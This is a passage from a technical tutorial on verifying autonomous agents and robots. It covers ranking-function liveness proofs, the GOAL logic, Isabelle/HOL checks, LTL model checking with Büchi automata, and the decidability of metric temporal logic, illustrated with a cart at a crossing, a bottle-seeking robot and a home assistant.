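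Ranking functions can be less obvious than this. Lotan and Shoham describe a ring of machines, some of which hold a "privilege". At each step, one privileged machine, chosen arbitrarily, takes a turn and passes its privilege to its right-hand neighbour. The property to prove is that machine 0 eventually gets a turn. The rank is the total number of places the privileges have to travel to reach machine 0. With five machines, numbered 0 to 4, and privileges at machines 2 and 4, the rank is 3 + 1 = 4. If machine 2 takes a turn, its privilege moves to machine 3 and the rank falls to 3. If machine 3 goes next, its privilege merges with the one at machine 4 and the rank falls to 1. Every turn taken by a machine other than 0 lowers the rank by at least 1, so the proof needs no fairness assumption.

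Many systems do need one, because a step that would help can be put off while other steps happen. Bargmann and Wehrheim (2026), in *Towards Proving Liveness on Weak Memory (Extended Version)*, use an older rule for this, due to Zohar Manna and Pnueli. To prove G (φ → F ψ), one divides the way to the goal ψ into stages and picks a helpful step for each stage. One then shows that:

1. Whenever φ holds, the system is at the goal or in one of the stages.
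2. Every possible step either lowers the rank, leading to the goal or to some stage, or leaves both the stage and the rank as they were.
3. The helpful step of a stage always lowers the rank.
4. The helpful step is possible throughout its stage.

If the system stayed in a stage forever, the helpful step would stay possible forever, and weak fairness requires such a step to happen. In a small example, one thread frees a lock and then sends a signal. A second thread, if it has found the lock taken, rereads the signal in a loop until it changes. Looping brings the second thread no closer to finishing, but the first thread's steps do, and weak fairness guarantees that they happen.

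That isn't quite enough on a real processor, because a value written by one thread may not be visible to another right away. Bargmann and Wehrheim therefore count internal steps of the memory as helpful too, with a separate fairness assumption. This let them prove that the Ticket lock, a queueing lock, never starves a thread under two models of memory with such delays, for any number of threads.

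The rule with stages doesn't apply to the cart if entering is the helpful step. A waiting cart cannot enter while the lamp is red, so the fourth condition fails. The arrival proof therefore relies on the lamp being green infinitely often rather than on weak fairness.

### The robot that looks for a bottle

Clark and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to the bottle robot's program, beliefs and surroundings. The robot's top procedure has four rules. The robot stops if it sees a bottle close by, approaches if it sees one near or far, and turns right on the spot at speed 0.5 if it sees none. They claim that this last rule eventually brings a bottle into view.

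Let *spinning* mean that the robot is rotating at speed 0.5 and not moving forward, and let *in-front* mean that there is a bottle in front of it. Written out, the action assumptions (a, b), the physics assumption (c), the sensor assumptions (d, e) and the one that links neighbouring steps (f) are:

- (a) While the robot executes "turn right at x", its rotation speed is x.
- (b) While it executes no "move" command, its forward speed is 0.
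- (c) G ((spinning W in-front) → F in-front).
- (d) If a bottle is in front of it, it believes that it sees one.
- (e) If no bottle is in front of it, it does not believe that it sees one.
- (f) Its speeds don't change between the end of one step and the start of the next.

Here is the argument line by line.

1. Take any step i at which the robot believes that it sees no bottle.
2. The first three guards all require a visible bottle, so the last rule fires. The robot executes "turn right at 0.5" and no "move" command.
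3. By (a) and (b), the robot is spinning once it has acted.
4. Suppose that a bottle is in front of it at some later step. By (d), the robot then believes that it sees a bottle, so an earlier rule takes over, as claimed.
5. Now suppose that no bottle is ever in front of it after step i. By (e), it never believes that it sees one. The last rule therefore keeps firing, and the robot is spinning after every action.
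6. By (f), it is also spinning each time it senses its surroundings, so it spins without interruption.
7. This makes *spinning W in-front* true, because W allows its left side to hold forever. By (c), a bottle is eventually in front of the robot, which contradicts the supposition in line 5.

Assumption (c) is that turning eventually brings the robot to face a bottle. The liveness proof depends on it because it is the only assumption that contains "eventually". The others describe a single state or the link between two neighbouring states, so without (c) the robot could spin forever at an empty table and still satisfy them. The rest of the proof shows that the program keeps the robot turning and that the robot changes what it does once a bottle is in front of it.

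In simple cases a designer could prove (c) from something more basic. Suppose there is one bottle, it doesn't move, and it is within the camera's range. Then the angle the robot still has to turn decreases. Speed 0.5 in the example means 0.5π radians per second, so a full circle takes four seconds. The proof requires the angle to shrink by at least some fixed amount at each step, since a positive real number can decrease forever without reaching zero.

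Assumption (e) guarantees that there is a real bottle when the robot starts to approach. We can prove that the robot moves on to an earlier rule without (e), by considering in lines 4 and 5 whether the robot ever believes that it sees a bottle. This works because guards are about beliefs, so a robot that only imagines a bottle also moves on.

The proof covers only the lowest-priority rule. Showing that the robot ever gets close to a bottle would also require proving that approaching a far bottle makes it near and approaching a near one makes it close. Both steps need further assumptions about movement, for example that driving forward with the bottle in the centre of the view shortens the distance. Clark and colleagues do not work these out.

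### Why progress of every rule is not enough

If someone proved that all the rules make progress, the program would have Nilsson's regression property, and an undisturbed robot would move up the list of rules to the goal at the top.

If a person keeps moving the bottle, as in the chase that Clark and colleagues describe, the robot never reaches it, even though every rule meets its requirement. With the rules numbered 1 to 4 from the top, an undisturbed robot that starts without a bottle in view activates them in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. If somebody pushes the bottle away every time the robot is near it, the order is 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on forever. Rule 3 satisfies regression because it gets the robot near the bottle each time. Rule 2 never finishes, but this doesn't violate regression either, because regression only covers actions that the robot keeps up, and the guard of rule 2 becomes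 false before the robot gets close.

For the ranking rule, the rank is the number of the active rule. Regression guarantees that the rank goes down if nothing interferes with the agent. The proof of "eventually" also requires that the rank never goes up, which regression does not guarantee.

Nilsson was aware of the gap, writing that the goal will be achieved "so long as the environment does not too often frustrate" the normal effects of actions. He chose not to define this condition more exactly, remarking only that one could give a probabilistic analysis. For example, if every attempt has at least a one in ten chance of going undisturbed, whatever happened before, the robot eventually succeeds with probability 1. But the trace on which somebody moves the bottle every time is still possible, so *F close* remains unproved.

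The simplest assumption that completes the proof is F G ¬disturbed, meaning that interference eventually stops for good. After the last disturbance, the rank only goes down. This is a strong assumption when people are around. An occasional quiet period would be enough if it were long enough, but regression only guarantees progress "eventually", so the designer can't tell from it how long the period must be. If each of the three lower rules took at most ten seconds to bring about an earlier one, thirty quiet seconds would be enough. Proving this requires formulas with time limits.

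### GOAL: one logic for actions and another for runs

The bottle proof reasons directly about traces. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues) introduces GOAL, a programming language whose logic lets a verifier work from the program text alone, without reasoning directly about traces.

A GOAL agent has a set of beliefs, a set of goals and a list of conditional actions. A goal describes a state the agent should bring about, such as having bought a certain book, but not how to reach it. The agent drops a goal when it believes it has achieved it, unless the programmer tells it to drop the goal earlier. A conditional action pairs an action with a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals. Several actions may be possible at once, and the language does not fix their order. It only guarantees weak fairness, which means that every action is selected infinitely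 often. If an action is not possible when it is selected, nothing changes.

The lower layer of the logic describes single actions with Hoare triples, a standard notation from program verification. The triple {φ} b {ψ} means that if φ holds before the agent attempts action b, ψ holds afterwards. The verifier supplies triples stating which beliefs each action changes and which it leaves unchanged, since the logic does not assume that beliefs persist by default. The effects on goals follow from the rule about dropping goals. For example, {goal p} b {bel p ∨ goal p} holds for any action other than an explicit "drop".

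The upper layer is a temporal logic with three main notions. *φ unless ψ* means that once φ is true it stays true until ψ is, if ψ ever is; in LTL this is G (φ → φ W ψ). *φ ensures ψ* adds that ψ does eventually happen. *φ leads to ψ* links such steps into chains, so φ no longer has to stay true along the way. The two layers meet in a rule for proving *φ ensures ψ*:

1. For every action b of the agent, show {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}.
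2. For at least one action b, show {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ}.

The first condition alone proves *φ unless ψ*. If ψ is "false" and φ holds at the start, this condition becomes the induction rule for G φ. The second condition identifies a helpful action. Its triple can be true only if the action is possible whenever φ ∧ ¬ψ holds, because an impossible action would change nothing and leave ψ false. Fairness then ensures that the agent carries out the action.

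De Boer and colleagues use this logic to prove that a shopping agent buys two books online. The agent can go to the bookshop's site, search for a book, put it in the cart, and pay. The proof is a chain of seven "ensures" steps, from the user's home page to the purchase of both books. The proof branches at the second step because the agent may search for either book first.

After the first book is in the cart, the agent may pay at once or go back for the second book. To handle both cases, de Boer and colleagues first prove that this condition, once true, stays true: either the book is in the cart and the agent still has the goal of buying it, or the agent believes that it has bought the book. Like the counter at the crossing, this condition carries a fact from earlier steps to the point where the proof uses it.

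The proof establishes only that the agent will *believe* it has bought both books. Under one of the supplied triples, the agent believes after paying that it has bought what was in the cart, and no separate assumption connects this belief to a real purchase. Nothing outside the agent changes its beliefs either, so nobody else can empty the cart without the agent knowing. The bottle robot's proof was harder because Clark and colleagues stated assumptions linking belief to reality and had to use them.

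### What Isabelle/HOL adds

Proofs of this sort involve many small cases, and a person can easily skip one. In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, Jensen rebuilt the GOAL logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The user writes a proof with some automatic help, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. Jensen's example is an agent that goes to a room, walks up to a block, picks it up, returns to the drop zone and puts it down. The proof is a "leads to" chain with one link for each action.

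Jensen also proved in Isabelle that the rules of the logic are sound, meaning that they never derive a false statement about an agent from true ones. The proof covers the step from Hoare triples to "unless" and "ensures", so anyone who verifies another agent this way can rely on that step.

The user must also prove in Isabelle that the supplied triples are consistent. If in one triple the agent believes it is holding the block after "pick up", and in another, under the same conditions, it does not, no agent could satisfy both, and proofs based on them would be worthless. Jensen's framework accepts a specification only if, for every action and every state of beliefs and goals, there is an outcome that satisfies all the triples at once. Jensen proves that an agent meeting such a specification exists. Consistent triples can still misdescribe what a robot's gripper does.

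The link between the proof and the running program is also partly informal. Jensen had earlier outlined how to translate GOAL code into the logic mechanically, but did not formalise that translation in Isabelle. If the translation is wrong, the proof applies to a different agent from the one that runs. The block-fetching agent is also a much simplified version of real code.

This takes a lot of work. The framework is about 2,400 lines long and the example another 1,100, even though the agent never has more than one sensible action to choose from. Jensen calls such proofs tedious and notes that Isabelle's automation is not designed for them. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022), a paper on robot software, objects that the method handles only one agent with one goal, does not support communication, and requires users who know Isabelle.

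## Checking a property by machine

The crossing has few enough states for a computer to go through all of them. There are four cart positions, two lamp colours, three values of the counter c (the promised train-free steps that remain) and either a train or no train, which makes at most 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 states. To check the no-collision requirement, a program can follow every possible step from the initial state and look for a collision. This doesn't work for arrival, because no single state violates an "eventually". The standard method of model checking covers every LTL formula:

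1. Negate the requirement, which gives a formula for the bad traces.
2. Turn this formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the bad traces.
3. Combine the automaton with the model of the agent and its environment.
4. Search the combination for a cycle that the automaton accepts. Such a cycle is a counterexample. If there is none, every trace of the model meets the requirement.

### From a formula to an automaton

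A Büchi automaton reads a trace one state at a time. It has a finite set of states of its own, some of which are marked as accepting. It accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. An ordinary automaton accepts its input if it stops in an accepting state, but that rule can't apply to a trace, which never ends.

For the cart, the formula to check is the arrival requirement with its assumption about the lamp, G F green → G (waiting → F across). Its negation is

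G F green ∧ F (waiting ∧ G ¬across)

On a bad trace, the lamp is green infinitely often, but from some step at which the cart is waiting, it never gets across. This automaton accepts those traces:

| Automaton is in | Trace state it reads | Automaton goes to |
|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | any | q0 |
| q0 | cart waiting | q1 |
| q1 or q2 | cart not across, lamp red | q1 |
| q1 or q2 | cart not across, lamp green | q2 (accepting) |

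When the cart is waiting, the automaton can either stay in q0 or move to q1. Moving to q1 is a guess that the cart will never get across. If the cart gets across, no row of the table applies and the guess has failed. If the cart never gets across, every green lamp takes the automaton to q2, so the automaton visits q2 infinitely often exactly when the lamp is green infinitely often. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one way of guessing succeeds.

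The product of the model and the automaton consists of pairs (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. A pair (s, q) leads to (s′, q′) if the model can step from s to s′ and the automaton can go from q to q′ when it reads s. The crossing has at most 48 × 3 = 144 pairs. There are infinitely many traces, but an infinite run through finitely many pairs must revisit some pair. So if the model has any bad trace, it has one with a finite beginning followed by a cycle that contains an accepting pair and repeats forever.

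### Nested depth-first search

One common way to find such a cycle uses two searches, one inside the other:

```
outer(p):
    mark p as seen
    for each successor r of p:
        if r is not seen: outer(r)
    if p is accepting: inner(p, p)

inner(p, seed):
    mark p as flagged
    for each successor r of p:
        if r = seed: stop and report a cycle
        if r is not flagged: inner(r, seed)
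```

The outer search visits every pair that the run can reach. Once it has explored everything that follows an accepting pair, it starts an inner search for a path from that pair back to itself. When the program reports a cycle, the outer search's path is the beginning of the counterexample and the inner search's path is the cycle.

Inner searches skip pairs that earlier ones have flagged, so the program visits each pair at most twice. If there is a cycle through an accepting pair, the program still reports one. Suppose some inner search misses a cycle, and let b be the accepting pair where the first such search starts. An earlier inner search, from an accepting pair a, must have flagged a pair on that cycle, so a leads to b. The outer search finished with a before b, so the path from a to b passes through some pair that the outer search had entered but not finished when it finished with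 a. That pair leads to a, because the outer search reached a through it. So a also lies on a cycle, and the inner search from a would already have reported it, since the search from b was the first to miss one.

### A cart that is too careful

To see a counterexample, suppose that the designer of the invented crossing adds a precaution to the cart's first rule: "if waiting, the lamp is green *and there is no train on the crossing*, enter". The no-collision check still passes, as the cart still enters only on green. The arrival check fails, and the search can return this:

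| Step | Cart | Lamp | c | Train | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | waiting | red | 0 | no | q0 |
| 1 | waiting | green | 2 | yes | q1 |
| 2 | waiting | red | 1 | no | q2 (accepting) |
| 3 | waiting | red | 0 | no | q1 |
| 4 | as at step 1 | | | | q1 |

The lamp turns green while a train is still passing. The lamp's guarantee allows this, because a green lamp only rules out trains at the next two steps. The cart waits for the train to leave, and by then the lamp is red again. This sequence can repeat forever, so the lamp can be green infinitely often while the cart never moves.

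The designer can drop the precaution, which is unnecessary because the cart doesn't reach the rails until the next step. The designer can instead keep it and make the stronger assumption that the environment satisfies G F (green ∧ ¬train). The counterexample doesn't show which repair is right. With the original rule, the search goes through 32 pairs, built from 14 reachable model states, and finds no accepting cycle. The automaton reaches q2 only after a green lamp, and by then the cart is moving and will not come back.

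### Why the number of states explodes

The search takes time proportional to the size of the product, so the time grows linearly with the size of the model. It can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, since each added operator can double the size of the automaton. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem solvable in polynomial memory.

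Most requirements are short, so the size of the model is usually the bigger problem. One more yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states. A second cart at the same crossing quadruples the number, from 48 to 192, and ten carts give about 12.6 million.

The number of reachable states grows further when agents exchange information. Rakib (2011), in *Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents*, measured this for agents with rules such as "from A1 and A2, conclude B1", which combine facts in pairs until a single conclusion is left. One agent that starts with eight facts has 26 reachable states. Two agents that start with four facts each, and can copy facts from one another, have 336,156. With sixteen initial facts, one agent has 784 reachable states and two have about 23 billion.

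Mocha, the checker in these experiments, can handle this many states because it is symbolic, which means it stores whole sets of states as compact diagrams instead of visiting the states one by one. It needed 57 minutes for the 23 billion states, and under two hours for a single agent with 128 facts and about 4 × 10²² states. But the diagrams can outgrow the memory. Rakib found that this depends heavily on how many moves are possible from each state, and each additional agent multiplies the number of joint moves.

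### Checking robots that follow rule lists

In *Automatic Verification of Teleo-reactive Programs Using a Model Checker*, Sato built a compiler for TeleoR, the language of the bottle robot. It translates TeleoR programs into input for MCMAS, a symbolic checker for systems of several agents. TeleoR can express any computation, so no tool can decide every question about every program, and the compiler accepts only a restricted class. MCMAS uses a different temporal logic, CTL, but this makes no difference for the requirements here. Sato checked three requirements for each program: some rule always applies, procedure calls never nest too deeply, and the robot eventually reaches its goal.

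The smallest program makes a robot turn left until a box is in front of it, and then grab the box. Without any assumptions about the environment, the first two requirements hold and the third fails. In the counterexample, the robot is holding a ball, which it has to release first. It executes "release" at every step, but the ball stays in its gripper forever because the model doesn't connect actions to their effects.

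The user can therefore give the compiler a list of assumptions. Four are enough for this robot to reach its goal:

- What the robot sees and holds doesn't change unless the robot does something.
- Releasing always empties the gripper.
- Grabbing an object straight ahead always works.
- If the robot keeps turning left, it eventually sees the box straight ahead.

The last one serves the same purpose as the physics assumption in the hand proof about the bottle robot. The compiler turns it into a fairness condition, so MCMAS ignores cycles in which the robot turns left forever without facing the box.

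Sato also used the compiler to debug a program that builds a tower of three blocks. MCMAS returned a run in which the robot repeatedly picks up a block and releases it while hovering over several places at once, forever. Sato changed the program so that the robot keeps moving until it is above only one place, and all three requirements then held. Sato conceded that the original run may not be possible in reality. The list of assumptions could not rule out a block being in two places at once, so the fault was at least partly in the model of the world. The same limitation forced Sato to check the program from one starting arrangement at a time.

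| Program | States, no assumptions | Time | States, with assumptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box grabber | 256 | 0.004 s | 512 | 0.017 s |
| Bottle collector | 32,768 | 0.006 s | 79,872 | 0.24 s |
| Tower builder | 8.4 million | 0.03 s | 432 | 0.51 s |

The numbers in the second column are 2⁸, 2¹⁵ and 2²³ because each fact that the robot can believe doubles the count. Assumptions usually add states because the model must then store the robot's last action and previous beliefs. The tower builder is an exception, probably because its assumptions fix the starting arrangement and stop the blocks from moving by themselves. Checking time depends only loosely on the number of states, as expected of a symbolic checker.

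### The fridge door and the kitchen

The Care-O-bot is a commercial robot assistant for the home. At the University of Hertfordshire it runs in a suburban house full of sensors, under a set of rules grouped into behaviours. Each behaviour has preconditions, a priority and a flag that determines whether another behaviour can interrupt it. Dixon, Webster and colleagues (2014), in *The fridge door is open*, used model checking to prove properties of these behaviours, on a model written by hand. Gainer, in *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, automated the translation into the input language of the checker NuSMV and tested seven LTL properties. The results matched those from the handwritten model. Four of the seven show how much depends on priority and interruption:

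| Property | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge door is open and the user doesn't know yet, the robot eventually goes to the living room and then reports it | false | a behaviour with higher priority may run instead |
| The same, once the robot has scheduled the fridge behaviour | true | the behaviour carries out all its actions |
| If the user selects "go to kitchen" and the robot has scheduled this behaviour, it eventually gets there | false | another behaviour may interrupt it |
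| If the robot executes "raise tray", the tray goes up and then the robot records that it is up | true | nothing can interrupt this behaviour |

A "false" in this table does not necessarily indicate a bug. The designers presumably want an open fridge to take precedence over a trip to the kitchen, in which case the requirement was too strong. The user may still want to know whether interruptions can keep the robot out of the kitchen forever, and answering that requires an assumption about how often they happen.

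The size of the model depends on how it treats time. Some preconditions require a fact to have held for a certain period, such as the door having been open for 30 seconds. By default, Gainer's translator ignores these conditions when the period is short compared with one step of the model. The resulting model is about eight times smaller than the handwritten model. With the conditions included, it is about twice as large. The rules had no formal semantics, so Gainer had to work out their meaning from examples and by asking the people in Hertfordshire. If this interpretation is wrong anywhere, the model differs slightly from the real robot, and the proofs may not hold for it.

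Webster, Dixon and colleagues used a different approach for the same robot in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*. They modelled the robot and its surroundings in Brahms, a language for describing how people and machines work together, and automatically translated that model for an existing checker.

### Leaving out detail

After the experiments with Mocha, Rakib concluded that systems of realistic size could not be checked without reducing the number of possible moves. TVRBA, a tool developed at the University of Nottingham, does this in two ways. First, the designer specifies the order in which an agent applies its rules, so the checker doesn't have to try every order. Second, the designer fully describes only the agents of interest and replaces each of the others with an LTL formula about its outward behaviour, such as "answers every question within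 five steps". TVRBA then produces input for the Maude system's LTL checker.

Checking a single agent with 128 facts took one second with a fixed rule order, compared with 6,472 seconds in Mocha. The largest case had 2,048 facts and took about three hours and forty minutes. The result applies only to agents that use this order.

A more realistic case is an alarm system for patients at home, in which a central planner gets alarm levels from home computers and decides whom to contact. Rakib checked whether the planner contacts the emergency operator within n steps if there is a medium alarm and both the doctor and the nurse have replied that they are busy. This is true for n = 3, and proving it took 72 seconds with one patient and 165 seconds with two. For smaller n it is false, and the checker found a counterexample in less than a tenth of a second. Such a difference in time is common, since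 a search can stop at the first violation but has to cover every possibility to prove there is none. The formulas that replace the sensors, doctors and nurses are environment assumptions, so the proof doesn't apply if a real sensor, doctor or nurse responds more slowly than the formulas assume.

Counterexamples can also serve as plans. Rakib used Mocha to check the claim that two agents could never reach their conclusion, and the counterexample showed how they could reach it. When one agent has seven of the eight facts and the other has the eighth, they need eight steps if they send one message, or six if they send three.

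### Verifying what the agent decides

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, consider systems in which a control system steers a vehicle and an agent program makes the decisions, often in place of a human operator. They leave most of the world out of the verification and check the agent's decisions in light of its beliefs. The requirement G ¬bad becomes G bel ¬bad, meaning that the agent believes at every step that nothing bad is the case, and F good becomes F bel good.

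The checker AJPF runs the agent's actual program in a modified Java virtual machine that can go back and try alternatives, so it needs no separate model of the agent. Whenever the program reads sensor data, AJPF tries every combination of inputs the designer has listed. In one example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a buried person. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square.

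To derive a fact about the world from this result, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square, it is always right about which square it is in, and the person doesn't move. An automatic prover then derived that the robot finds the person. Without the third assumption the derivation fails, because the person might always be somewhere else when the robot arrives.

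They also checked an agent that moves a satellite into formation and switches fuel lines if a thruster breaks. They had already tested it in simulation and on hardware, but AJPF still found cases the program did not handle, such as a thruster that breaks again after a successful repair.

| Requirement on the satellite agent | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| It eventually believes that it is holding its position (no thruster can break) | 33 | 10 s |
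| It eventually believes this, or believes that a thruster is broken (any of three can break) | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min |
| It eventually believes that it is holding its position, if repairs work (one thruster can break) | 2,890 | 7 min |

All three checks assume that planning and carrying out a plan succeed. The third should have covered all three thrusters, but the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and the extra conditions made it too large to build in reasonable time. Running real code is also slow. The second check went through three or four states per second, whereas a symbolic checker handled the millions of states in Sato's tower builder in a fraction of a second.

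These proofs do not show whether the beliefs are true. A cart that always believes the lamp is green passes this kind of check, as long as it enters only when it believes so. The no-collision requirement therefore also depends on the sensor assumption G (bel green → green), which someone has to establish by testing or analysing the sensor.

Dennis and colleagues accept this limit and argue that nobody can model the real world accurately enough to remove it. A checker that includes a detailed model of the world also depends on assumptions, but they are embedded in the model's code, where users may never notice them. When the assumptions are written as formulas next to the result, a specialist can examine each one. If an agent replaces a human operator, it is also reasonable to judge it as one would judge the operator, by whether it makes the right decision given the information it has.

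Their example of a car with cruise control combines two proofs. Another group had already proved, with a tool for continuous motion, that cars in a lane don't collide if each one accelerates only at a safe distance from the car in front. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit and responds to the driver's pedals, and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. If that belief is always correct, the earlier proof applies to this car too.

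Trying every combination of inputs means checking cases that seem impossible, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at the same time, although a faulty sensor could report that. Each extra sensor also multiplies the number of cases. The designer still chooses the list of possible inputs by hand. In the satellite example, the list contains no messages from unknown or malicious agents, so the proofs don't cover them.

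### When to prove by hand

A hand proof is the better choice if the number of states has no fixed limit. The search robot's result covers a three-by-three grid, and a four-by-four grid would need a new check. A hand proof that the number of unvisited squares keeps falling would cover grids of every size. A hand proof is also better for quantities that vary continuously, like the angle the bottle robot still has to turn, and for systems with any number of agents.

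Proof by hand is also better when the designer needs to know why a requirement holds. A checker that finds no violation normally returns only "true". The hand proofs about the crossing also showed which requirement depends on the lamp turning green. To learn this from a checker, the designer would have to drop the assumption that the lamp turns green and run the checker again, as after changing a rule.

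When a set of rules is finite and may still contain mistakes, it makes sense to try a machine check before a hand proof. A failed hand proof can mean that the requirement is false or only that the invariant is too weak, and finding out which may take a while. A checker that finds a violation returns a trace, which the designer can follow step by step to see whether the rules, the assumptions or the requirement should change.

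## Rules that depend on time

The cart gets across three steps after the first green lamp, but the assumption G F green puts no limit on how long it waits for that lamp. To prove a limit, the designer needs formulas that mention amounts of time. Time can enter a rule in three ways:

- A deadline limits how long a response may take. For example, a request must get a grant within 5 steps.
- A delay separates an action from its effect, as in TEAL's rules with effects several steps ahead. For example, a door opens exactly 3 steps after someone presses a button.
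- A period of validity restricts when a rule applies at all. For example, a rule may be in force only for the first 60 steps of every 100.

### Counters and bounded operators

Plain LTL can express all three. For short times, a chain of X operators is enough, so "a grant within 2 steps" becomes grant ∨ X grant ∨ X X grant. For longer times, it is easier to add a counter to the state. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Koymans introduced in 1990, attaches time bounds to the operators instead. The formula φ U≤5 ψ holds at a step if ψ holds at that step or within the next 5 time units, and φ holds at every step from that one until ψ does. Similarly, F=3 φ means φ holds exactly 3 time units from now, and G≤59 φ means φ holds from now through 59 time units from now.

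| Kind | With a counter | With bounded operators |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | n is the age of the oldest unanswered request: G (n < 5) | G (request → F≤5 grant) |
| Delay | a press sets m to 3, and m counts down to 0 and then switches off: G (m = 0 → open) | G (press → F=3 open) |
| Period | s runs from 0 to 99 and starts again: G (s < 60 ∧ guard → X effect) | G (start → G≤59 (guard → X effect)), where *start* marks the first step of each cycle |

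One counter is enough for the deadline, however many requests are open, because a grant in time for the oldest request is also in time for the others. One counter is not enough for the delay, because presses at two successive steps require the door to be open at two different steps, and resetting m at the second press erases the record of the first. The model must instead store whether there was a press at each of the last three steps. This difference causes much more trouble when time is continuous.

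### How long the cart may have to wait

Suppose the lamp at the invented crossing now follows a timetable. It is in use for steps 0 to 59 of each 100-step cycle, and it is green at least once in any 10 consecutive steps of use. The cart may enter only while the lamp is in use, so its first rule becomes "if waiting, the lamp is in use *and* green, enter". The cart can now reach the crossing at any step, rather than starting there.

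With s as the position in the cycle, the assumption about the lamp is G (s ≤ 50 → F≤9 green), since the last stretch of ten steps in use begins at s = 50. The designer wants the smallest b for which G (waiting → F≤b across) is provable. There are two cases:

| Cart reaches the crossing at | Green comes no later than | Cart is across no later than | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 to 50 | s + 9 | s + 12 | 12 steps |
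| s = 51 to 99 | 109 | 112 | 112 − s steps |

The worst case is a cart that arrives at step 51. The lamp then has only nine steps of use left, and it can be red for all nine if it was green at step 50. It then goes out of use until step 100 and may stay red until step 109. The cart enters at step 109 and is across at step 112, 61 steps after it arrived. The provable bound is therefore 61 steps, and this trace is a counterexample to a bound of 60.

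A cart that enters at step 59 is still on the rails at steps 60 and 61, when the lamp is out of use. The cart is safe because the green lamp at step 59 rules out trains for the next two steps. If that guarantee ended with the timetable, the no-collision proof would fail. A designer who limits a rule to a set period also has to decide what happens to commitments still open when the period ends.

The bounded requirement is a safety property, so a model checker can look for a single bad state instead of a cycle. But the cycle counter multiplies the number of possible states by 100, and a counter for the cart's waiting time multiplies it by 62. The timetable here is known in advance, but in other environments the rules in force may change without notice.

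### Continuous time and timed automata

A discrete-time model leaves out whatever happens between steps. If a step lasts one second, a train that passes in 0.4 seconds may not appear in any state. Steps of a tenth of a second would capture it, but each counter would then need ten times as many values. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*, write that discrete time gives theories that are more tractable but correspond less closely to physical reality.

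In continuous time, a trace is a sequence of events, each with a real-valued timestamp. The timestamps never decrease, and in an infinite trace they grow without bound, so only finitely many events can occur in a finite time. However, one time unit can contain any finite number of events.

The standard model for such systems is the timed automaton, due to Rajeev Alur and David Dill. It is a finite automaton with clocks that all run at the same speed. Each transition can have a condition on the clocks, such as x ≥ 2, and can reset some of them to zero. *MightyPPL* (Ho, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lamp with a button. The lamp blinks when the user pushes the button, then three more times at intervals of exactly 1 time unit. One clock, x, is enough to model this. A push resets x and sets the number of remaining blinks to three. When x reaches 1, the lamp blinks, x resets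 to zero and the number of remaining blinks drops by one.

The clock x can take infinitely many values, but the automaton only compares it with 1. A checker therefore needs to distinguish four cases: x is 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, or greater than 1. Since zero to three blinks can remain, there are at most 16 combinations. If there are several clocks, the checker must also record the order in which they will reach their next whole numbers, but the number of cases, called regions, stays finite.

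Ho and colleagues checked ten properties of this lamp, each in less than 0.4 seconds. Two failed. One required the lamp to go dark for 2 time units within 5 units of every push, which a user can prevent by pushing the button every 3.9 units. They also checked Fischer's protocol, a classic mutual exclusion algorithm that relies on timing. A process is not guaranteed to enter its critical section within 10 time units of its request, because it can wait arbitrarily long before taking the last step. To prove a deadline, the model must force the step, since a clock condition on a transition only permits it at certain times.

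### Why exact times cause trouble

Timed automata cannot express some simple properties, such as Ouaknine and Worrell's example "no two events are exactly one time unit apart". To check this property directly, an automaton would need a clock for every event in the last time unit. Each automaton has a fixed number of clocks, but there is no limit on the number of events.

The formula G (p → F=1 q) raises the same problem. If p happens at times 0 and 0.3, q must happen at exactly 1 and again at exactly 1.3. If the formula instead allows q anywhere between 1 and 2 time units later, a single q at 1.5 satisfies both requirements. Srivathsan and Vishwanath (2026) base a decision procedure on this observation in *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic*. For each "until" that is not yet satisfied, the procedure stores an obligation with its age and a guess of the time left until it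 is met. The procedure can drop an obligation that another makes redundant, and if the formula contains no exact times, a bounded number of obligations is enough.

Formulas in metric temporal logic (MTL) that specify exact times can describe any computation by a Turing machine, a model of a computer with unlimited memory. A series of events within one time unit can represent the machine's entire memory, since any number of events fits in that unit. A formula can then require each symbol to reappear exactly one unit later, except where the machine changes it. The formula is satisfiable if and only if the machine halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, so none can decide satisfiability for all such formulas.

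Researchers long believed that this argument proved undecidability for every logic that can express G (p → F=1 q). Ouaknine and Worrell found that it fails if traces record only events and the logic has only future operators. The formula makes every p lead to a q one unit later, but it cannot exclude an extra q when nothing happened one unit earlier, because there is no event at that earlier moment at which to evaluate the formula. The simulated machine's memory can therefore contain symbols that the machine never wrote. This makes the problem decidable over finite traces. If the system is observed at every instant, or the logic has past operators, formulas can exclude the extra symbols and the original argument holds.

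The main results on satisfiability are these:

| Logic | Time and traces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MTL | discrete | decidable, with memory exponential in the formula's length |
| MTL | continuous, observed at every instant | undecidable |
| MTL | continuous, events only, finite traces | decidable, but extremely expensive |
| MTL | continuous, events only, infinite traces | undecidable |
| MITL: MTL without exact times | continuous | decidable, with exponential memory |
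| MITL with only intervals that start at 0 or never end | continuous | decidable, with polynomial memory, like LTL |

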